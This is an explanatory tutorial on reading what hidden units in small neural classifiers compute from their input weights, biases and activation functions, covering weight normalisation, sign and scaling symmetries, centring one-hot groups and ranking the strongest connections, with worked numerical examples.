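# Interpreting hidden units in small neural classifiers from their input weights

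## What a hidden unit computes and what its input weights can show

An artificial neural network is a system of simple computing units joined by connections, each of which has a number called its weight. A neural classifier is a network that sorts its inputs into categories. Input units hold the description of a case, output units give the answer, and hidden units sit in between. The task specifies what the input and output units should do, but not what the hidden units should do. *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) points out that training must therefore determine when each hidden unit should be active, and that this "amounts to deciding what these units should represent".

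Training leaves no record of what a hidden unit has come to represent except the network's weights. The easiest way to find out is to look at the unit's input weights, the numbers that multiply each of its inputs. Inputs with large positive weights push the unit towards activity, and inputs with large negative weights hold it down. A weight reading is a statement of what a unit responds to, made from its input weights and bias without running the network. In a small network, a person can produce one from a printed list of these numbers.

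### The arithmetic of one unit

Take a network with n inputs and one layer of m hidden units. Hidden unit j first computes its net input:

zⱼ = wⱼ₁x₁ + wⱼ₂x₂ + … + wⱼₙxₙ + bⱼ

Here x₁ to xₙ are the input values, the w's are the input weights and bⱼ is the bias, a constant that sets how much evidence the unit needs. Rumelhart and colleagues treat the bias as the weight on an extra input that always has the value 1, which makes it equivalent to a threshold of the opposite sign. The unit then applies an activation function f to the net input, and its activity is hⱼ = f(zⱼ). Each output unit repeats the procedure on the hidden activities, with output weights v and a bias of its own:

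yₖ = g(vₖ₁h₁ + vₖ₂h₂ + … + vₖₘhₘ + cₖ)

Suppose a hidden unit has four binary inputs A, B, C and D, with weights 4, 3, −6 and 0.5, and a bias of −2. With A and B on and the others off, the net input is 4 + 3 − 2 = 5. Turning C on lowers it to −1. The net input is above zero for six of the sixteen possible input patterns, exactly those with A or B (or both) on and C off. Switching D on or off never changes whether the net input is above zero. The weight reading is "A or B, and not C".

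With the same weights but a bias of −5, A alone gives −1 and B alone gives −2. The unit now needs both, so the reading becomes "A and B, and not C". The bias is therefore necessary, along with the weights, to tell an "or" from an "and".

### Three activation functions

The effect of a large weight on the unit's activity depends on f. Most small networks in the literature use one of three functions. The sigmoid, or logistic function, f(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), rises in an S-curve from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at z = 0. The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, gives 0 for negative net input and passes positive net input through unchanged. The bell-shaped (Gaussian) function, f(z) = exp(−π(z − μ)²), reaches 1 when the net input equals μ and falls towards 0 on both sides. In *Connectionist Representations of Tonal Music*, Dawson (2018) calls hidden units that use this function "value units". The table applies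 all three functions to the example unit, with the bias at −2 and μ at 0.

| Inputs on | Net input | Sigmoid | ReLU | Bell-shaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | −2 | 0.12 | 0 | 0.00 |
| A | 2 | 0.88 | 2 | 0.00 |
| B | 1 | 0.73 | 1 | 0.04 |
| A, B | 5 | 0.99 | 5 | 0.00 |
| A, C | −4 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.00 |
| A, B, C | −1 | 0.27 | 0 | 0.04 |
| A, B, C, D | −0.5 | 0.38 | 0 | 0.46 |

Under the sigmoid, a positive weight always raises activity and a negative one always lowers it, but the size of the effect depends on the current net input. Turning A on raises the unit's activity from 0.12 to 0.88 when nothing else is on. With B already on, the same weight of 4 raises it only from 0.73 to 0.99, and with C on, only from 0.0003 to 0.02. The effect varies because the slope of the curve is h(1 − h), which is greatest at h = 0.5 and approaches zero as h approaches 0 or 1.

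A ReLU unit outputs its net input when that input is positive and 0 otherwise. Feucht and Bau (2024), in *Neuron Interpretation*, describe a unit with weights 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01 and incoming activities of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. The products are 0.068, −0.008 and 0.606, so the third connection supplies nearly all of the unit's activity of 0.666. Another unit in their example has weights −3.33, −4.50 and −0.92 and no bias, so it outputs 0 for any non-negative incoming activities.

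With the bell-shaped function, the sign of a weight does not determine whether its input raises or lowers the unit's activity, because a net input far from μ in either direction turns the unit off. In the table, turning on A and B almost saturates the sigmoid unit but leaves the bell-shaped unit at zero. Turning on all four inputs produces only a weak response in the sigmoid unit but the strongest of the sixteen responses in the bell-shaped unit. To find what turns a bell-shaped unit on, one has to look for inputs whose weights cancel. In Dawson's chord classifier, for instance, one value unit turns on for chords whose notes are split evenly between positive and negative weights, and off for chords whose notes all have weights of the same sign.

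### Two things "represents" can mean

"Unit j represents F" has at least two meanings in this literature, and input weights are much better evidence for one than for the other.

Hinton (1986), in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, took the more modest view. To avoid awkward questions about whether a network really understands what "old" means, he proposed describing units that respond to people in a family tree only by the set of people for whom each unit is active. Each unit then partitions all the people into two subsets, and a good representation is a set of partitions that makes the regularities of the domain easy to express. He conceded in a footnote that units with intermediate activity have borderline cases, and he treated the clean partition as a useful idealisation. The sigmoid column above also has intermediate values, so one has to choose a cut-off, say 0.5, before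 the unit divides the sixteen patterns into six and ten.

The more demanding view ties representation to use. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review across philosophy, neuroscience and computer science, separates four properties an internal state may have: it carries information, the information is useful for the system's goals, later stages can use its format, and later stages do use it. On the loosest conception the review describes, any non-constant function of the input represents the input, so Hinton's partition qualifies. On the strictest, the state must have a causal effect downstream. Baker and colleagues do not rank these conceptions, since different research projects need different ones. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024), a survey, is closer to the view based on use. Its appendix on features treats a feature as a unit of data that is useful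 for future computations, and warns that people often use the input to explain what is really an aspect of hidden computation or of the output.

In a small network from the paper by Rumelhart and colleagues, the partition that a hidden unit makes is very different from the feature that the output unit uses it to detect. The network learned to detect whether a row of six binary inputs is symmetrical about its centre, using two hidden units. One of them has the input weights 14.2, −3.6, 7.2, −7.2, 3.6 and −14.2. Weights at mirror positions are equal and opposite, so any symmetrical pattern sums to zero and the negative bias keeps the unit off. The magnitudes are roughly in the ratio 1 : 2 : 4, so no asymmetrical pattern sums to zero. The other hidden unit has almost exactly the same weights with the signs reversed. Each unit therefore partitions the 64 possible patterns into 28 that turn it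 on, which are half of the asymmetrical ones, and 36 that don't. Activity in either hidden unit signals that the pattern is not symmetrical and suppresses the answer "symmetrical" at the output unit. One unit's input weights give its partition exactly, but finding the simpler feature that the output unit relies on also requires looking at the second hidden unit and the output weights.

A hidden unit's input weights, together with its bias and activation function, determine how it divides the inputs. Hinton (1992) makes nearly the same point for a general audience, writing that the weights between input and hidden units determine when each hidden unit is active. Input weights are only indirect evidence of how the network uses that division. A hidden unit whose output weights are all zero still divides the inputs in two, but the division has no effect on the network's answer. Large input weights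 can at most suggest that a unit helps with something, without indicating what, and mainly in networks trained with weight decay, a penalty that shrinks every weight a little at each step so that only useful ones stay large.

Work on large language models supports separating what activates a unit from how the unit affects the output. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that becomes active mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance, and whose activity makes the model more likely to write about war. Together, these suggest trade wars and bidding wars, which neither would suggest alone. The paper compares descriptions based on the inputs that activate a feature with descriptions based on its effect on the output, across several models. The input-based descriptions were better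 at predicting what activates the feature but generally worse at predicting what it does, often by wide margins. They came from example texts rather than weights, and the models are vastly larger than a six-input symmetry detector. But input weights also show only the input side, so there is no reason to expect descriptions based on them to avoid the same problem.

### Why images are the easy case

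The most familiar pictures of a network's weights show the first layer of an image classifier. Each input there is a pixel, so one unit's weights can be arranged on the image's grid to form a small picture, in colour if the input has red, green and blue channels. The lecture slides *Understanding How ConvNets See* (Guerzhoy, 2017) give the usual interpretation, which is that the weights serve as a template and the unit is most active when the input looks like them.

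Among all inputs of a fixed overall length ‖x‖ = ρ, the weighted sum w·x is largest when x points in the same direction as w, so that x = ρw/‖w‖. If f rises with the net input, the best input is therefore a scaled copy of the weights. This result requires inputs that can take any value, including negative ones (pixels measured from an average grey, for example). It fails for binary inputs, where the net input is largest when every positively weighted input is on and every negatively weighted input is off, whatever the sizes of the weights. The example unit above reaches its maximum with A, B and D on, although D is almost irrelevant to it. The "best input" for a unit in a logic task can therefore include inputs that barely affect the unit, and identifying them requires the sizes of the weights.

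The input weights of units in deeper layers don't correspond to pixels, because their inputs are other hidden units. Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) gave the classic account of how to interpret such weights in *Visualizing Weights*. They compared a network's weights to a compiled computer program, which keeps the instructions but loses the variable names. In a convolutional network, which slides small grids of weights across the image, the weights from one earlier unit to one later unit still form a small grid that a researcher can draw. The drawing means little unless the researcher knows what the two units represent, so Voss and colleagues labelled each unit with a feature visualization, an image optimised to excite the unit strongly. They described these images as automatic variable names. In one example, the weights of a unit that detects cars favour windows in the upper part of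 its field and wheels in the lower part.

They mostly looked at the largest weights, and said they did not know how much the many small ones contributed. Multiplying the weights of successive layers together, to see how a unit depends on something two layers back, could mislead. The same earlier source can excite or inhibit a unit that detects boundaries in either direction, depending on the context. These effects cancel in the product, so the source seems to have no influence.

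### Inputs without a picture

The inputs for a logic problem, a family tree or a chord have no pixel grid, so the experimenter chooses their order. Reordering the inputs along with their weights doesn't change the function the network computes, but it may hide a pattern that was easy to see. Rumelhart and colleagues arranged the displayed weights of their kinship network with twelve English people in one row and their Italian counterparts directly below, which makes a unit that separates the two nationalities easy to spot. Interpreting Dawson's chord units similarly takes knowledge of music theory, because the notes with positive weights in the unit described above look like an arbitrary half of the scale until one knows that they lie a whole tone apart.

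Many such tasks name their items with a one-hot group, a set of input units of which exactly one is on. Hinton chose this coding for people to make every pair equally similar in the input and to remove any cue that might have suggested the useful features. Any grouping in the trained weights must then come from the relationships in the training examples. One-hot groups also make the arithmetic simple. If a single group feeds a hidden unit, the net input for Colin is the weight from Colin's input unit plus the bias. The bias is the same for everyone, so ranking the weights ranks the people by net input. Hinton called these weights the unit's "receptive field" in the space of people. When two groups feed the same unit, each net input includes one weight from each group, so an interpretation of the unit has to describe pairs of items.

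The reader decides how to group and name the connections, so an interpretation can be wrong even when the arithmetic is right. This is one reason to work in a fixed order. The reader first makes the weights comparable, since a weight of 3 has a different effect on an input that runs from 0 to 1 than on one that runs from 0 to 100. The reader then ranks the weights to find the strongest positive and negative connections, and groups and names them. Next, the reader uses the bias and the activation function to write a rule for when the unit is on, and looks at the output weights to see what the network does with it. The reader can then test this interpretation by running the network on its inputs and by removing the unit to see which answers change.

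## Making the weights comparable before reading them

Two networks can give the same output for every input and still have very different weights. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys the changes to a network's weights that leave its function unchanged. Some of these changes turn a small weight into a large one or a positive weight into a negative one. The size or sign of a raw weight may therefore reflect how the inputs were measured or how training happened to go, rather than what the unit computes.

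### Inputs in different units of measurement

Suppose one input to a hidden unit is a person's height in metres, with a weight of 5. If the experimenter records height in centimetres instead, the input values become 100 times larger, and a weight of 0.05 gives the same net input. Height may then fall from the top to the bottom of a list of inputs ranked by weight size, although the unit responds to height in the same way.

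Multiplying each weight by the standard deviation of its input removes the effect of the input's units. If heights have a standard deviation of 0.1 metres, or 10 centimetres, a weight of 5 per metre and the equivalent weight of 0.05 per centimetre both give 0.5, the change in net input when height rises by one standard deviation. Moving the zero of a scale, as in converting Celsius to kelvin, changes only the bias. To make biases comparable too, one can measure each input from its mean and add the original weight times that mean to the bias.

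A binary input that is on in a fraction p of cases has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)), which is 0.5 for p = 1/2 and about 0.1 for p = 1/100. Multiplying each weight by its input's standard deviation turns a weight of 6 on the rare input into 0.6 and a weight of 2 on the common one into 1, so the order reverses. To write a rule, one needs the raw weight, which is the change in net input when the input comes on. The scaled weight shows how much the input contributes to the unit's variation over the data. In a logic task that presents every combination of inputs equally often, all the standard deviations are 0.5 and the two rankings agree.

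An input that is off in every training case has a standard deviation of zero. It never affects the error, so training without a weight penalty leaves its weight at its random starting value. That value can be fairly large, but multiplying it by the input's standard deviation correctly reduces it to zero.

### Scaling a ReLU unit

For a ReLU, f(az) = a·f(z) whenever a is positive. Multiplying a unit's input weights and bias by a therefore multiplies its activity by a, and dividing its output weights by a cancels the change. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) gives the general formula, including the bias.

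The example unit from the previous section has weights of 4, 3, −6 and 0.5 and a bias of −2. If its output weight is 1, setting a = 10 changes the weights to 40, 30, −60 and 5, the bias to −20 and the output weight to 0.1. With A and B on, the original unit has an activity of 5 and contributes 5 to the output. The rescaled unit has an activity of 50 and contributes 50 × 0.1 = 5. Turning C on as well makes both contributions zero.

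Rescaling doesn't change the ratios between a ReLU unit's input weights, so the unit's inputs can still be ranked by weight. The sizes of the weights can't be compared between units, because each unit can have its own a. One way to make units comparable is to divide each unit's input weights and bias by the length of its input weight vector (the square root of the sum of squares) and multiply its output weights by the same number. Another is to compare the product of each unit's input and output weight vector lengths. The example unit has an input length of 7.83 and an output weight of 1. Rescaling changes these to 78.3 and 0.1, but the product is still 7.83. *Optimal Sets and Solution Paths of ReLU Networks* (2023) uses this product to measure a unit's total magnitude when choosing which units to remove.

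The problem also affects large networks. *A Rescaling-Invariant Lipschitz Bound Based on Path-Metrics for Modern ReLU Network Parameterizations* (Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues, 2024) compares two ways of choosing which weights to delete from ResNet-18, an image classifier with about 12 million weights. The usual way is to delete the smallest. The paper's alternative scores a weight by multiplying the weights along each path that runs through it to the output, then adding up the absolute values of these products, a total that rescaling can't change. After retraining, the two methods gave equally accurate networks when they deleted between 10% and 80% of the weights. But when Gonon and colleagues first rescaled the trained network at random, deletion by size picked different weights and accuracy dropped sharply, while the path method picked the same weights as before.

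Weight decay removes much of this freedom. If a unit has input length W and output length V, multiplying its input weights by a and dividing its output weights by a makes its share of a squared penalty a²W² + V²/a². This is smallest when a² = V/W, which makes both lengths √(WV), or 2.80 for the example unit. Units in a ReLU network trained to convergence with equal decay on both layers therefore have equal input and output lengths. Hinton trained his family-tree network with weight decay, although its units were not ReLUs.

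Sigmoid and tanh units can't be rescaled this way, as *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) points out. With A, B and C on, the sigmoid version of the example unit has a net input of −1 and an activity of 0.27. Multiplying its weights and bias by 10 reduces the activity to 0.00005. With only A and B on, the same change raises the activity only from 0.993 to 1.000, so no single change to the output weight can compensate in both cases. The size of a sigmoid unit's weights therefore indicates how sharply the unit switches, but it stops being informative once the unit saturates. If every net input is above 8 or below −8, every activity is within 0.0004 of 0 or 1, and doubling all the weights barely changes the activities.

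In a ReLU network, other weight changes can also leave the output unchanged, depending on which units are on. The unit in Feucht and Bau's example that always outputs 0 would still do so with any other three negative weights. Units that are on for every input behave as if they had no activation function, so they can be replaced by linear combinations of one another if the output weights are adjusted to match. Suppose two hidden units compute x₁ and x₂, and the output is 3h₁ + h₂. Two units that compute x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, with the output 2h₁ + h₂, give the same result, 3x₁ + x₂. (With binary inputs, a bias of 1 keeps the second unit's net input from going negative, and an output bias of −1 cancels it.) The first pair looks like two detectors for single inputs and the second looks like a sum and a difference, but both networks behave identically, so their behaviour gives no reason to prefer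 either description.

### Flipping all the signs

The tanh function, an S-curve from −1 to 1, satisfies tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). Changing the sign of a tanh unit's input weights, bias and output weights therefore leaves the network's output unchanged. After this change, the example unit has input weights of −4, −3, 6 and −0.5 and a bias of 2, and its reading changes from "A or B, and not C" to "C, or neither A nor B". Both readings describe the same division of the inputs, with the two sides swapped.

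A sigmoid unit needs one more adjustment, because its activity runs from 0 to 1 and σ(−z) = 1 − σ(z). A unit with output weight v contributes vσ(z) = v − vσ(−z), so after the flip its output weight is −v and the next unit's bias increases by v. If the example unit has an output weight of 2 and feeds a unit with a bias of 0.5, the next unit's total input with A and B on is 2 × 0.9933 + 0.5 = 2.487. After the flip, it is −2 × 0.0067 + 2.5 = 2.487. If the hidden unit feeds several later units, each one's bias increases by the original weight from the hidden unit to that unit.

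A bell-shaped unit centred on zero has the same activity at z and −z, so flipping the signs of its input weights and bias does not change its output. If its centre μ is not zero, μ must change sign too. ReLU units do not have this symmetry.

Flipping a hidden unit means negating its bias as well as its input weights. The two hidden units in the symmetry detector of Rumelhart and colleagues have nearly opposite input weights, but both have negative biases, so they are not flipped copies of each other.

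For some networks, mathematicians know that the list of freedoms is complete. In *Irreducible shallow tanh neural networks are a manifold*, Bioli, Gonnella and colleagues (2026) prove a result that goes back to a 1992 paper by Sussmann. It covers networks with one layer of tanh units, none of them redundant. This means that every unit has some non-zero input weight and some non-zero output weight, and no two units have the same input weights and bias, even after flipping the signs of one unit's input weights and bias. If two such networks compute the same function, they differ only in sign flips and in the order of their hidden units. With three hidden units, that leaves 2³ × 3! = 48 versions of the weights. Bioli and colleagues also show how to convert sigmoid networks into tanh networks, so the same conclusion holds for sigmoid networks.

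The proof requires the two networks to give the same outputs for every input in some continuous region. Logic and kinship tasks supply only a finite list of binary patterns, and many more sets of weights can give the same outputs on a finite list.

### Centring a one-hot group

Exactly one input in a one-hot group is on at a time, so adding a constant to every weight in the group adds that constant to the unit's net input on every example. Subtracting the same constant from the bias cancels the change. The table shows a unit that receives one of three colours and one of two shapes.

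| | Red | Green | Blue | Square | Circle | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw weights | 1 | 2 | 6 | −4 | 0 | −1 |
| Centred weights | −2 | −1 | 3 | −2 | 2 | 0 |

The raw weights suggest that every colour excites the unit and that circles make no difference. Centring subtracts each group's mean (3 for colour and −2 for shape) from its weights and adds both means to the bias. This leaves the net input of every combination unchanged. For a blue square, it is 6 − 4 − 1 = 1 before centring and 3 − 2 + 0 = 1 after. The centred weights show that the unit favours blue over the other colours and circles over squares. The centred bias is the average net input over all six combinations. A positive weight is now one that was above its group's average, which is the only sense of "positive" that the network's behaviour supports.

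Zamuner and De Los Rios (2021), in *Interpretable Neural Networks Based Classifiers for Categorical Inputs*, made the same correction, which they called "gauge fixing", a term from physics. They rewrote a digit classifier's output scores as a sum of contributions from single inputs, pairs of inputs and so on, with each pixel's brightness level coded as a one-hot group. Centring made the separate contributions comparable, and maps of the single-pixel contributions then resembled the digits. Those contributions alone classified only 72.5% of the test images correctly, compared with 90.8% when they added pairs and 91.4% for the whole network, so much of the network's accuracy depended on combinations of pixels.

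Biologists have the same problem with models that predict the activity of a DNA sequence from the letter at each position. *Gauge fixing for sequence-function relationships* (Posfai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) shows one model of how a protein binds to DNA with three different sets of weights. One set is centred, another gives weight zero to the letters of a natural reference sequence, and the third gives weight zero to the best letter at each position. The difference between the weights of any two letters at the same position is the same in all three sets. Subtracting the weight of a reference item can be more useful than subtracting the mean for seeing what changes when, say, Colin is replaced by someone else. If some items are much more common than others, centring with a mean weighted by frequency makes the bias equal to the average net input over the data.

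Weight decay selects one version of the weights, but not always the centred one. *Gaugefixer* (Martí-Gómez, McCandlish and Kinney, 2026) uses a small example with a bias of 0 and weights of 0 and 2 for two items. Any bias z with weights −z and 2 − z gives the same results. A squared penalty on the two weights alone, (−z)² + (2 − z)², is smallest at z = 1, which is the centred version. If the penalty includes the bias, the minimum moves to z = 2/3, giving weights of −0.67 and 1.33. Centring the weights is therefore safer even after training with decay.

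Centring also allows a fair comparison of whole groups. If the items in a group are equally common, the standard deviation of the group's contribution to the net input is the root mean square of its centred weights. In the table this is 2.16 for colour and 2 for shape, so the two groups matter about equally. For a group, this number replaces the weight-by-weight scaling used for numerical inputs.

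Output weights need similar treatment if the network ends in a softmax, which turns the net inputs of the output units into probabilities that add up to 1. Zhao and colleagues note that adding the same amount to every output unit's net input leaves these probabilities unchanged. Suppose a hidden unit has output weights of 5, 3 and 1 to three classes. Subtracting their mean gives 2, 0 and −2, so the unit supports the first class against the third rather than supporting all three.

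### Reordering and merging hidden units

Swapping two hidden units, along with all their weights and biases, changes nothing except their labels. Training starts from random weights, so "unit 3" in one run has no special relation to "unit 3" in another. Six hidden units can be ordered in 720 ways. To find out whether two runs learned the same feature, one has to match units by what they compute, and there may be no match because the runs may have learned different features.

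Two identical units can also divide their combined output weight in any way. If both feed the same output unit with weights of 5 and −2, they act exactly like a single unit with a weight of 3, but viewed separately, one seems to support the answer and the other to oppose it. *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks* (2023) describes an algorithm that puts tanh networks into a standard form by merging redundant units, flipping signs and sorting the remaining units.

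### Inputs that go together

Suppose two binary inputs are always equal in the training data. Weights of 4 and 0, 2 and 2, or 7 and −3 then give the same net input in every training case. In the ranked list, however, the first pair would look like one important input, the second like two moderate ones, and the third like a strong exciter beside an inhibitor. Posfai and colleagues show that different weights can give the same weighted sums exactly when the columns of the input table are linearly dependent, meaning that some of them, with nonzero multipliers, add up to zero in every case. A one-hot group and the bias input together meet this condition, because the group's columns always add up to 1, the constant value of the bias input.

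When two inputs usually agree, shifting weight from one to the other has little effect on the net input. If they differ in 2 cases out of 100, replacing weights of 4 and 0 with 2 and 2 changes the net input only in those two cases, by 2 each time. Training may not strongly favor either version.

Weight decay tends to spread weight evenly across identical inputs. If two of them share a total weight of 4, an even split gives a sum of squares of 2² + 2² = 8, while putting all the weight on one gives 4² + 0² = 16. With ten identical inputs, each would have a weight of only 0.4. All ten would rank below an unrelated input with a weight of 1, although their combined effect is four times as large. An L1 penalty, the sum of absolute weights, is the same for 4 and 0 as for 2 and 2, so it doesn't determine how the weight is shared.

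Scaling by standard deviations doesn't solve this. If each of the two identical inputs has a standard deviation of 0.5, weights of 7 and −3 scale to 3.5 and −1.5, but their joint contribution has a standard deviation of only 2. It is better to report the combined effect of such inputs. Attributing the effect to one of them requires cases in which they differ. Turning on only the second input lowers the net input by 3 if the weights are 7 and −3, but raises it by 2 if they are 2 and 2. Zhao and colleagues call changes that preserve the output only on particular data "data-dependent" symmetries. Replacing weights of 7 and −3 with 2 and 2 is a simple example, because it preserves the output on all the training data but can change it on new cases where the inputs differ.

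### Whether large weights mark important units

Even after these corrections, starting with the hidden unit that has the largest weights assumes that this unit contributes most to the network's output. Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, tested this assumption on networks that classify handwritten digits from MNIST. Each network had one hidden layer of 5 to 200 units. They trained the networks with an L1 penalty, an L2 penalty (on squared weights, like weight decay) or no penalty, and ran ten trials of each set-up.

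They measured a unit's importance by its Shapley value, a quantity from game theory that divides a team's winnings among its players. The calculation starts with all the hidden units switched off and switches them on one by one in a random order. A unit's Shapley value is the average change in accuracy when it joins, taken over many such orders. This handles redundancy better than removing one unit at a time. Suppose a network has two units, and accuracy is 10% with neither and 90% with either or both. Removing one unit from the full network leaves accuracy at 90%, which makes both look useless. In the Shapley calculation, whichever unit joins first adds 80 points and the other adds none, so each averages 40.

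Dixit and colleagues then compared these values with the mean of each unit's absolute incoming and outgoing weights. Without a penalty, the correlation was close to zero in networks of up to about 50 hidden units, roughly the number needed to do the task well. It rose in larger networks. With an L1 penalty, it was high at every size.

Dixit and colleagues suggest, as one possible explanation, that every unit contributes in a network that is only just large enough, so weight size is a poor indicator of importance. A larger network has spare units, and a few units can come to dominate and grow larger weights. Their experiments removing units from 200-unit networks fit this explanation. Removing the 40 most important units reduced accuracy to chance level in the networks trained with a penalty, but only to 50% in those trained without one. Removing the other 160 did no harm in the networks trained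 with a penalty and slight harm in the others. They add that learning rates and starting weights might also affect the correlation.

The study's measure was an average of raw weights, so a pixel at the edge of the image, which is almost always blank, counted as much as one in the middle. A measure that accounted for input variation, or for the scaling freedom of ReLU units, might track importance more closely. The finding is still a reason for caution with small logic and kinship networks, because many of them have barely enough hidden units for their task. Unless training included a penalty on the weights, there is little reason to expect the unit with the largest weights to matter most. The study compared whole units, so its finding doesn't apply to ranking the inputs within a single unit.

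### The corrections in order

The order matters because some corrections change the numbers that others use. Steps 1, 4, 5, 6 and 7 should leave the network's final outputs unchanged, which one can check by running the old and new versions on the same cases. Steps 2 and 3 prepare a separate list of weights for ranking.

1. Centre each one-hot group by subtracting its mean from its weights and adding the mean to the bias.
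2. Multiply the weight of every other input by that input's standard deviation. Keep the unscaled weights for writing rules.
3. Look for inputs that are equal, opposite or strongly correlated in the data, and treat each such set as a group.
4. For ReLU units, divide the centred input weights and the bias by the length of the input weight vector, and multiply the output weights by the same number. Leave sigmoid, tanh and bell-shaped units at their original scale.
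5. For tanh, sigmoid and bell-shaped units, choose a sign convention, such as making the largest input weight positive. Flip the units that break it, with the adjustments to output weights, later biases or μ that their activation function requires.
6. Merge hidden units that now have the same input weights and bias by adding their output weights. Replace any unit whose activity is the same for every possible input with an addition to the later biases. Copies may not look alike until the earlier steps have removed differences in group means, scale and sign.
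7. If the network ends in a softmax, centre each hidden unit's output weights across the classes, and centre the output biases in the same way.
8. When comparing training runs, match the hidden units by their corrected weights and ignore their numbers.

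## Listing the strongest connections and naming the unit

Once the weights are comparable, the reader sorts them and takes the strongest positive and negative weights from the two ends of the list. The reader then looks for what the inputs at each end have in common and proposes a name for the unit. Finally, the reader searches the whole list for exceptions, which are either inputs that fit the name but have the wrong weight or strongly weighted inputs that don't fit it.

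Suppose a unit receives a one-hot group of animals. Its centred weights begin with eagle 2.9, sparrow 2.7, gull 2.6, bat 2.4 and wasp 2.2, and end with mole −2.1, trout −2.3 and penguin −2.5. The name "flies" fits all eight animals. The top three suggest "bird", but that name doesn't explain the strong positive weights for bat and wasp, or why penguin has the most negative weight. A reader who stopped after the top three would have kept the wrong name, so the search for exceptions has to continue past the list of strongest connections.

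### Where to stop the list

Any cutoff discards small weights, which together can add more to the net input than a few large ones. For example, a unit might have two weights of 3 and forty weights of 0.3. If all 42 inputs are on, the two large weights add 6 to the net input and the forty small ones add 12. A list of the two strongest inputs would then cover only a third of the total absolute weight. Reporting this share next to the list shows how much the list leaves out.

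The effect of the small weights also depends on how their inputs vary. If the 42 inputs are independent and each is on half the time, the forty small weights add an average of 6, which acts like an addition to the bias, and their contribution has a standard deviation of only 0.95. The contribution of the two large weights has a standard deviation of 2.12, so they account for 83% of the variance in the net input, which is also their share of the total squared weight. If the forty inputs turn on and off together, their joint contribution has a standard deviation of 6, and the list of two leaves out most of the variation in the net input. It therefore helps to report the share of squared weight too, and to check whether the inputs left off the list are correlated.

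Small weights within a one-hot group can't add up, because only one of the inputs is on at a time. The drawback of a cutoff within such a group is the number of items it leaves undescribed.

A list that covers most of the weight can still leave out something essential. In the symmetry detector of Rumelhart and colleagues, each hidden unit has input weights of about ±14.2, ±7.2 and ±3.6, and the four largest make up 86% of the absolute weight. But all three pairs of inputs matter equally to the task. If the ±3.6 weights were set to zero in both hidden units, the network would classify 8 of the 56 asymmetrical patterns as symmetrical, namely those whose only mismatch is in the pair with those weights.

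Other units have no strong connections to list. *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (2025) describes a small trained network in which one hidden unit has a small positive weight on every input variable. Sorting these weights would still produce a top five, but the fifth might be barely larger than the sixth. If the weights are nearly equal, the unit roughly counts how many inputs are on, which describes it better than any name based on the top inputs.

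*Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025) uses a statistical rule to set the cutoff for large models. Its method, WeightLens, describes the units of a transcoder, a network trained to imitate one layer of a language model with units that are rarely active. The method is based on the assumption that a connection is meaningful only if it is much stronger than the others. It selects words and word fragments whose connection strength to a unit lies more than 4 standard deviations from the mean in GPT-2, or 4.5 in two newer models. For connections from units in earlier layers, the threshold is 3. WeightLens then runs the model and discards any candidate that doesn't activate the unit, because many units respond to context and the weights alone can mislead.

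This rule suits a vocabulary of many thousands of items, of which a unit may respond to a handful, but it doesn't transfer to small networks. In a list of n numbers, none can lie more than √(n − 1) standard deviations from the mean, so a unit with 12 inputs can't have a weight more than about 3.3 standard deviations from the mean. If a unit has weights of 1 from twelve people and −1 from twelve others, the pattern is clear, but every weight is exactly one standard deviation from the mean and the rule would keep none of them.

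### Weights and contributions

A weight describes how a change in an input would affect the net input. An input's contribution is its weight multiplied by its value in a particular case. Landecker, Thomure and colleagues illustrate the difference in *Interpreting Individual Classifications of Hierarchical Networks* with a classifier that has two inputs, each with a weight of 2. For the inputs (3, −1), the contributions are 6 and −2. For (−1, 3), they are −2 and 6. The weights and the total of 4 are the same in both cases, but a different input makes the total positive each time.

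Ranking a unit's input weights describes the unit in general, but explaining its net input in a particular case requires ranking the contributions, which are the weights multiplied by their input values. If inputs are coded as 0 and 1, an input that is off contributes nothing, whatever its weight. If they are coded as −1 and 1, an input that is off contributes the negative of its weight, so it can be the largest contributor.

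A list of contributions can also omit a strong connection, because an input that is off contributes nothing. The example unit from earlier sections has weights of 4, 3, −6 and 0.5 for A, B, C and D and a bias of −2. With only A and D on, the contributions are 4 and 0.5 and the net input is 2.5. The list omits C, although C has the largest weight in magnitude and turning it on would lower the net input to −3.5.

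### How much of a name comes from the weights

Sorting groups the inputs, but the reader names those groups from prior knowledge. Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, separated the two steps experimentally. He gave Claude Opus 5.5, a large language model, every weight of several small image classifiers as text, with no way to run them. One classifier had learned CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, four of vehicles and six of animals. Seven of its hidden units have output weights of one sign for the vehicle classes and the opposite sign for the animal classes, and Claude named the data set with 90% confidence.

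Ahmed then reordered the outputs so that the vehicles were at positions 2, 4, 5 and 7. Claude still grouped those four outputs together, but it named the classes according to CIFAR-10's standard order, and every pair of classes it interpreted was wrong. When he scrambled the values within each layer, which reduced the classifier's accuracy to 8%, Claude's best guess was still CIFAR-10, at 45% confidence. These controls show that Claude can group outputs correctly while confidently giving them names that aren't based on the weights. Ahmed ran each control only once, on a single language model, so they don't measure how often such errors happen.

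People can make a similar mistake, because a short list will often have something in common by chance. Among 24 people, half of them English and half Italian, half men and half women, four chosen at random will all share a nationality or all share a sex 18% of the time. The chance rises with every further feature the reader considers. One safeguard is to group the inputs by weight before looking at their labels. Another is to shuffle the labels several times and see how often a plausible name still turns up.

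### A network trained on two family trees

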